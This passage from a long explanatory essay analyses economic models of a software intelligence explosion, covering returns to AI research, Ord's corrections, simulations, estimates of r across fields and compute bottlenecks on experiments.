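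Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient in every row, but a fairly small change in β determines whether they take three years or ten. The difference is hard to see early on, since the first two doublings take 11.2 months in the fastest case and 12.9 in the slowest. If the pattern in the fastest case continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 46 months (6/0.1294).

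The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. Their r is about 1.4, slightly below the 1.5 in the table. Yet each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. The case with r = 1.5 takes about 42 months, mostly because its λ − β is 0.2 instead of 0.39. Its slower first doubling accounts for only about six of the 25 extra months.

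A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. λ was meant to capture duplicated effort, which would have the opposite effect. It seems risky to rely on this estimate to forecast the effect of very large AI workforces. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, and that a research workforce of any size must solve some problems one after another.

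An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought gives an example that starts when AI is already as good as human researchers, with r at 0.7. The first doubling takes one month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months, which Forethought thinks might be comparable to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware together.

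### More researchers or better ones

All of this treats progress as getting more AI labour from the same chips. Ord points out that this describes a "labour explosion", in which the AI doesn't have to become more intelligent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that if only the quantity of labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models, which is hard to believe. The paper proposes splitting the self-improvement loop into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of computing on those tasks. Better capability lets AI take over new tasks, while better efficiency is like having more copies of the AI working on the tasks it can already do.

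This objection could make an explosion either more or less likely. Chan and colleagues note that if a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, a gain in ability is worth more than in the simple model, and the true r is higher. But if the easiest improvements only make mediocre AI researchers cheaper to run, they are worth less than in the model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a feedback loop gives that loop's strength, and acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. This condition doesn't require AI to do all the work or each gain in efficiency to produce a matching gain in labour.

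Jones's equation has one direct loop, from existing technology to new technology, with a strength of 1 − β. AI adds a second loop. A 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more AI labour, which speeds up research by λ%, so this loop has a strength of λ. Self-improvement overcomes diminishing returns if the two strengths add up to more than 1, so 1 − β + λ > 1, or λ > β. If people still do part of the research, or if better software improves AI only a little, the second loop is weaker and the sum may not exceed 1. Contrary to Good's argument, even full automation isn't enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

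Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. AI engineers' reports of their own productivity gains suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. It has been rising, so acceleration could soon become self-sustaining, but the estimate depends heavily on these self-reports.

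They add that a loop of this kind might make AI extremely good at optimising the code and algorithms that go into AI, without making it nearly as much better at other valuable work. This is a real possibility, because the skills the loop depends on are among the easiest to check.

The threshold of 1 resembles the one in Yudkowsky's reactor. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the comparison explicit by defining a "reproduction number" for AI research. If the number is above 1, each cycle of development amplifies the next. When several organisations share their improvements, as Hanson expects, the whole field can be above 1 even if each organisation alone would be below it.

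### Ord's two corrections

In the version of Jones's equation with AI labour, accelerating progress always reaches infinity on a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this follows from the equation's assumption that the speed of progress depends on some power of A.

The time needed for a small gain in A is the size of the gain divided by the speed of progress at that point. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral

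∫ dA / f(A)

where f(A) is the speed. If the result is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. If it is infinite, A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows.

| Speed of progress is proportional to | How A grows | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | As a straight line | No |
| A^0.8 (the example with r = 0.75) | As the fifth power of time | No |
| A (the example with r = 1) | Exponentially | No |
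| A log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A^1.2 (the example with r = 1.5) | As the fifth power of 1/(time remaining) | Yes |

Ord uses r for the exponent in the left-hand column, so his r for the last row is 1.2, while λ/β is 1.5. The border is at 1 for both.

In the A log A case, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and takes a year to reach 4, it reaches 16 after the second year, 256 after the third and 65,536 after the fourth. The growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at any given time. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and, because they share their results, each one's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. He admits that the range of such cases is narrow, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it.

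His other correction matters more. Jones's equation ignores the time that each trip round the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. He proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many trips.
- A must keep growing beyond every limit.

The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time is finite. Solomonoff's intervals do this, since each is half as long as the last. Trips that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every trip multiplies A by an enormous number. If the total is finite, there is an asymptote even if each trip adds only the same small amount to A.

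In the example with r = 1.5, this could start to matter at the sixth doubling, which takes three months. Later doublings take less. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can now take three months or more. If companies could not shorten training, each new model would have to be more than twice as efficient as the last to stay on the curve. This might work for a while, and the doubling time would continue to fall, but efficiency would still be finite on every date.

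Companies can shorten the loop, for example by training an existing model further instead of starting again. Ord describes loops of very different lengths. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out soon unless the slower parts improve too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can amplify itself.

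Ord concludes that measurements over any limited stretch of a curve can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because that depends on the whole curve. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against one, but neither is decisive. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

The asymptote matters little to anyone worried about a fast takeoff, because ten doublings in 35 months would be just as disruptive if the curve flattened in month 36. Ord's corrections are mainly useful for judging how long such a burst could last and what might end it.

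### A simulation of a software intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate such a burst in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) to estimate how fast it could be. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes the company gets no more chips from then on.

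They also allow for the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In their median case, labour and computing each have half the weight, which reduces the returns to parallel labour from λ to λ × 0.5, and r becomes (λ × 0.5)/β. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so progress slows down.

The simulation repeats three steps:

1. It doubles the quality of the software and adds the time taken to the clock.
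2. It lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software is as good as it can ever be.
3. It uses the new r to calculate how long the next doubling will take.

Davidson and Houlden run this many times, drawing four inputs at random from the ranges below.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
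| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from five researchers, who guessed that so much AI labour would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about 15 times for software. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more than extra copies because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious. For their median r, they started from a measurement of progress in image recognition and made five adjustments, including one that doubles it and one that nearly halves it.

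The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations by one estimate, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI of this kind would take 10^28. Software could then become 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do. They think human learning is also far from the limit of efficiency. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, so by the standards of today's AI it learns from very little data for its size.

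The simulation gives these chances:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means a year of progress at the recent pace, from software and chips together. Three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI could easily make more than 3 years' worth of progress in one year, and might make more than 10. They don't expect it to make 30 without a major new paradigm, meaning a kind of AI that improves greatly without needing much more effective compute.

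The one-year figures depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent progress, so with no new chips it must improve 6 times as fast as before to deliver three years' progress in one, and 20 times as fast to deliver ten years' progress. About 60% of the initial speed-ups they sample are above 6, and about 17% are above 20. If the pace stayed at its initial level, the chances would be 60% and 17%. The simulated chances are almost the same, at 57% and 18%, because over a full year the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

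Feedback matters more for short bursts of progress. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of three years' worth of progress in four months would be about 21%, half the simulated figure, and ten years' worth in four months would be impossible.

The conclusion about a 30-fold speed-up follows even more directly from the inputs. The simulation assumes that software is at most 16 years' worth of progress from its limits, so no run can contain more progress than that. Someone who thinks the limits are much further away has no reason to accept the conclusion.

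The other inputs mostly affect how long the acceleration lasts. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limits, and progress then starts to slow. A higher starting r makes the acceleration faster and longer, but it also brings software to its limits sooner. More distant limits prolong the acceleration.

In one of two variations, Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI's help with research builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. That version starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, so they raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance from those limits to 14 years. The chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year rose to 32%, while the chance of three years' worth barely moved, so the ten-year estimate appears much more sensitive to the assumptions.

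In the other variation, whenever progress becomes twice as fast, the company has to use some of its software gains to halve the length of training runs. This slows the acceleration a little and changes the results by only a few percentage points. It doesn't address Ord's objection, however, because training runs can still become as short as necessary. A minimum length of, say, one month would have tested the objection.

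The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers. It is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, someone who expects the first fully automated laboratory to be only three times as fast could accept every other assumption and still expect fairly modest progress that year.

### Adding chips and the wider economy

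Real companies would keep buying chips, which would add two more feedback loops. AI can help design better chips, which run more AI. AI can also earn money, which pays for more chips and more research.

In the example with r = 0.75, suppose each 1% gain in efficiency brings in enough revenue for the company to buy 0.5% more computing power. The company can then run more AI researchers, so the new loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Software alone had a total strength of 1 − 0.8 + 0.6, or 0.8, which was too weak for progress to accelerate. The new loop raises the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 93%, as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 45 months instead of 121.

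In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for explosive growth in an economy with many research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up software research. Higher output also finances more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, because the other loops could make up the difference.

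They also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite output on a definite date, within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do didn't prevent this, as long as automation spread to them quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate or for how long.

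The loops through chips and the economy are also much slower than the software loop. Chan and colleagues note that a company can put better software to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The example above assumed that revenue turns into chips at once. With realistic delays, the extra loops could still keep progress from fizzling out over a decade, but they would barely speed up the first few months after AI took over software research.

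## How quickly have returns to software research diminished so far?

The best-known evidence that new ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their most famous example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

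The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to question whether self-improving AI could keep accelerating. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more research effort than the last. Thorstad thinks that people who expect runaway improvement have not shown that AI would increase research effort fast enough to make up for this.

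The Moore's-law figure is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. A doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, so each one took only about 14% more research than the one before (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14). Research done entirely by AI would slow down only if that increase were above 100%. An increase of 14% corresponds to an r of about 5. Forethought gives Tom Davidson's estimates of r for computer hardware as about 7 historically and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both may be somewhat too high, because chip factories also improved through practice and larger scale, and the estimates count those gains as results of research.

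Returns to research have diminished much faster in the economy as a whole. American productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew 5.15% a year. Bloom and his co-authors' results imply an r of about 0.32, which means each doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the last. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong if AI software resembles the whole economy and weak if it resembles computer chips.

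The productivity figure is also less certain than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Estimating Idea Production*. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. They could not rule out, at the usual 5% level, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If it is assumed to have had an effect, r is about 0.25, close to the original figure, but without that assumption there is little reason to trust either number.

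### How researchers estimate r

The basic way to measure returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency on a fixed task by the growth rate of research effort. In computer vision, for example, the computing needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort.

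Dividing the growth rates gives the right answer when efficiency is growing at a pace that the growth in research can sustain. The chess program Stockfish, which has the best data of any software yet studied, shows what can happen otherwise. Erdil and colleagues worked through its record from 2013 to 2024:

1. For efficiency, they took the ratings of successive versions of the program. Running Stockfish on a computer twice as fast raises its rating by about 99 points, so they counted every 99 points gained from better software as a doubling of efficiency. Efficiency grew about 55% a year.
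2. For research effort, they took the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. This grew about 23% a year.
3. Dividing 55 by 23 gives an r of 2.4.

They then fitted Jones's equation to all 255 measurements. The best fit had λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so r = λ/β is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple division had given an answer almost three times too high.

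The fitted numbers also show why. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving nearly three times as fast, so on these figures its progress was bound to slow down. Simple division gives too high an r in this case because it treats the early, easy gains as sustainable. When progress is speeding up, it gives an r that is too low.

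For most kinds of AI, researchers have only one average growth rate over several years, so they can't tell whether their figure is too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume that software for language models has improved at a constant rate. They call the evidence for this quite weak, and they think progress may have sped up with reasoning models.

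### Estimates by field

Two of the fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, SAT solving and linear programming, are close to mathematics. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true, or shows that none exist. Linear programming finds the best choice when the goal and the limits are all simple sums, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient.

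The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, except those for chess and the estimate in the last row, which are 95% intervals, and Forethought's, which is a judgement. The fourth column converts r into how many times as much research each doubling of efficiency takes as the previous doubling did. A multiple below 2 corresponds to an r above 1.

| Field | r | Range | Research per doubling | Estimate by |
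|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times the last | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.6 times | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.5 times | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 1.2 times | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.9 times | Erdil and colleagues |
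| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 times | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software in general | None given | 1–4 | 1.2 to 2 times | Forethought |
| AI software, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9 times | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the calculated ranges, for SAT solvers and language models, lie entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. Chess, the one field with a detailed record, has a central estimate below 1.

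The ranges are wide because there is little data. For vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement per field. They started with a prior that gave a 90% chance that r was between about 0.03 and 37, and updated it on that one number. The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. In vision, the range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. This may be why such fits produce odd values like the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used. Ho and Whitfill accept that the separate exponents can be unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still usable.

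A field can have a high r and still progress slowly. SAT solvers doubled in efficiency about every two years, far slower than computer vision, which took nine months. Their r is higher than vision's because the number of people publishing on them doubled only about every eight years. Linear programming improved about ninefold in the 20 years to 2018, a doubling every 6.3 years, and its r is close to 1.

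The SAT figure deserves little weight because nobody measured the two-year doubling directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a paper that credited better algorithms with at least as much impact as better hardware, using Moore's law as the rate of hardware improvement. Without the SAT figure, the case that mathematical software has unusually good returns depends on linear programming, where the range is 0.25 to 3.10.

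Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached the range of 1 to 4 in their report for Forethought by starting from the fields above, mainly vision, and adjusting upwards. The measurements count only training efficiency, so they leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or building better software tools around it. They also don't fully count new abilities, which have done more to make AI useful than achieving old ones with less compute. Eth and Davidson suggest that each omission could make the true r up to twice as high. For the later improvements, they cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that the gain was equivalent to about tripling training compute each year, similar to the gain from better training algorithms, but for new abilities the doubling is a guess. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments to the vision figure lowered it slightly, to 1.2.

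The estimate of 1.07 comes from dividing an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 in the staff of leading laboratories. These rates are continuously compounded, so 0.86 means that staff multiplied by about 2.4 each year. The efficiency figure averages four sources, with half the weight given to the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. This price is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than training efficiency is, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. In the paper, an explosion depends on both this ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth and how fast AI takes over new research tasks.

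### Counting research effort

Each estimate needs a measure of research effort, and the choice of measure can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Ho and Whitfill got 1.89 for language models by counting published papers on language processing. That count leaves out most of the people who train models at AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025.

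OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3 times a year and its spending on computing about 3.7 times. Over the same years, better software cut the computing needed to train a language model of given quality by about a factor of three a year. As continuously compounded rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, and after some corrections Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the inputs accordingly gives

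r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is half the figure that counting papers gives for the same technology. Counting papers probably overestimates r here, because effort inside the companies has grown faster than the published literature.

Counting only research at the companies, by contrast, makes r too low. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other branches of AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections", which came largely from work on computer vision. Academic research has grown more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year. Dividing the paper's figure for efficiency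 growth by that rate would give an r above 4 instead of 1.07. But counting the whole sector is probably too broad, because many ideas from outside the companies have never been tried on very large models and may not work on them.

A new graduate and an experienced researcher also count the same in a headcount. If a fast-growing field takes in weaker researchers, true effort has grown less than the headcount, and the estimate of r is too low. People also move into fields that already look promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this even in chess.

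### Are the fields typical?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued that AI could soon compress many decades of progress into a few years. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum also objects that the evidence comes from a handful of narrow fields. These fields are not a random sample, because researchers picked ones where they could measure progress.

Katja Grace raised the same concern in 2013, after comparing software and hardware progress in chess, Go, physics simulation, SAT solving and a relative of linear programming. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020) report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that Grace regarded these figures as optimistic. Problems where progress is fast attract attention, and progress is probably easier on problems with a clear measure of success. Both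 effects make r too high as a guide to research in general.

A broader survey of algorithms, which Forethought cites, shows how much the choice could matter. On very large problems, nearly half of algorithm families saw almost no gain in efficiency over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter did so in under a year. The median family improved 28% a year, while American employment in programming grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4 for the median. For the families that barely improved, r must be close to zero however one counts the programmers.

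The objection is weaker for a software intelligence explosion than for science as a whole. An explosion needs rapid progress only in AI software, which is unusually easy to measure for the same reasons that it may be easy to improve. But it would be a mistake to apply an r of 1.4 from image recognition to biology, or even to the parts of AI research that no benchmark covers.

Within AI, measuring progress on a single fixed task can also make the estimate of r too high, because the compute needed to pass a narrow benchmark may fall quickly while broader ability improves more slowly. Forethought's upward adjustment corrects for the opposite bias, since measuring efficiency on old tasks misses what models have newly learned to do. I know of no measurement that compares the sizes of these two biases.

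### Computing power for experiments

Researchers made these gains partly by running more and larger experiments every year, on a rapidly growing supply of chips. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth in chips, so any estimate that credits all the progress to researchers overstates r for this purpose.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that if computing provides two-thirds of the research input and people one-third, increasing labour alone has only a third of the effect of increasing both. This correction lowers their estimate of r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision. It assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing computing power. If it can't, even a high r would not produce an explosion.

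Forethought makes a smaller cut, lowering its range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. It points out that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments each year. That helps only if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the models. The two estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how far small experiments can replace large ones.

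The chess figure is an exception. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests, so their 0.83 is the return to running more tests. It gives little idea of what would happen if a million excellent programmers joined the project but the number of tests stayed the same.

### A few discoveries that depend on scale

All these calculations treat efficiency as one number that researchers raise year by year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from.

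In one study, researchers trained small models, removing or replacing one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components changed the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, though multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with a generous allowance for improvements they didn't test, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale.

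They found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less, and at the amounts of computing common in 2017 the advantage would be about 77 times. The other change whose benefit depended on scale was a better rule for dividing computing between making a model larger and training it on more text.

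With these changes included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | No |

The factors multiply to give the total. On a logarithmic scale, the two that grow with scale make up 88% of it.

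Part of what looked like steady research progress was therefore a side effect of buying more chips. The computing used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. As it grows, the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens even if nobody discovers anything new. Progress looks exponential when measured against the LSTM, but could be zero when measured against another design.

For a period with no additional chips, this makes r too high, perhaps much too high. The 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale amounts to about 9% a year over 11 years. Comparing that with the recent growth in laboratory staff would give an r of about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if a company has enough training compute to use them. If AI researchers then made a great leap in algorithms, most of the benefit would come only with more chips.

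However, an r of 0.1 seems too pessimistic. A company that automates its research will already own an enormous number of chips, so a new discovery as good as the transformer would give its full benefit immediately, though the value of old discoveries would stop growing. The pace of progress would then depend on how often AI researchers could make such discoveries, and one or two in eleven years are too few to estimate a rate. Stockfish had a similar jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

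The totals depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and leading models have thousands of times more. The 3,360-fold gain is also less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill suggesting that the 22,000-fold figure could be about ten times too high, because models that used better algorithms also tended to use more computing. If so, the yearly growth rate, and any r based on it, would be about a quarter lower.

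The study does weaken one of Forethought's adjustments. Eth and Davidson raise r partly because they assume that gains from training multiply with gains from improvements made after training. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements, they got well under half the gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. They tested changes to the design and training of small models, so improvements made after training might overlap less, but a full doubling of r looks generous.

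Efficiency is the most important source of uncertainty in these models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* averages four growth rates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. In its simulations, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%.

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of old data will not settle the question and that researchers should run experiments instead. One experiment would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves its software. Another would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in very large ones. Only a few companies could run the second experiment at full scale, because it needs enough computing to train a leading model.

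## What could slow AI research once AI does most of the coding and mathematics?

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half spent running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes 50 days, so it is only twice as fast. Better coding AI can't shorten it further, because all the remaining time goes into experiments and decisions.

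More generally, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, the most a company can gain is a factor of 2 when p is 50%, 10 when p is 90%, and 100 when p is 99%.

This formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers with unlimited code might plan their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. A bottleneck therefore matters less when what AI makes plentiful, such as code, can replace more of what stays scarce, such as experiments.

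### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs labour to think of experiments and chips to run them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will increase its computing per worker by σ%. When σ is zero, the company needs the two in a fixed ratio, like cars and drivers, and when σ is large, they are almost interchangeable.

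A standard formula for total research effort F, with computing power K and labour L, is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of computing. When σ is exactly 1, it becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort rises if γ is one half, computing stays fixed and only labour grows.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
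| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Without limit | 2 | 512 | No limit | No limit |

Below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation and worked out when software progress would explode with a fixed number of chips:

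- If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, the same as r > 1.
- If σ is 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β, which is harder to meet because labour is only part of the research effort.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

With σ below 1, even an enormous AI workforce only brings research effort close to its ceiling. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, as it would in a laboratory with a fixed staff. If ideas were getting easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

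The estimate of σ used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggested that labour and computing were highly interchangeable and that an explosion was possible.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's leading models, rather than computing power in general. If a company has ten times as many research chips, but its leading model also takes ten times as much computing to train, it can run no more of these large experiments than before. By this measure, the cost of experiments rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate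 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing each company spent on research, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate uses raw computing, but allowing for the size of the leading models changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure. The data also come from years when computing grew faster than staff, whereas a software explosion would involve a huge increase in labour for each chip.

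The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest they can learn a fair amount. Small experiments would have underestimated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about tenfold, but would still have shown that the transformer was better.

Researchers might get round a shortage of large experiments by getting better at predicting full-scale results from small ones. If they could do this reliably with experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. A single improvement wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI researchers who kept getting better at such predictions could keep raising the number of useful experiments without buying chips. Better algorithms would not get round the shortage, because they raise the standard for a leading model as much as they raise the productivity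 of research chips.

A σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress either. In the table, 100 times as much labour with a σ of 0.9 makes research 7.5 times as fast, and that pace could last long enough to matter a great deal. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that the slower feedback loops through chips could still cause an explosion.

### Tasks that only people can do

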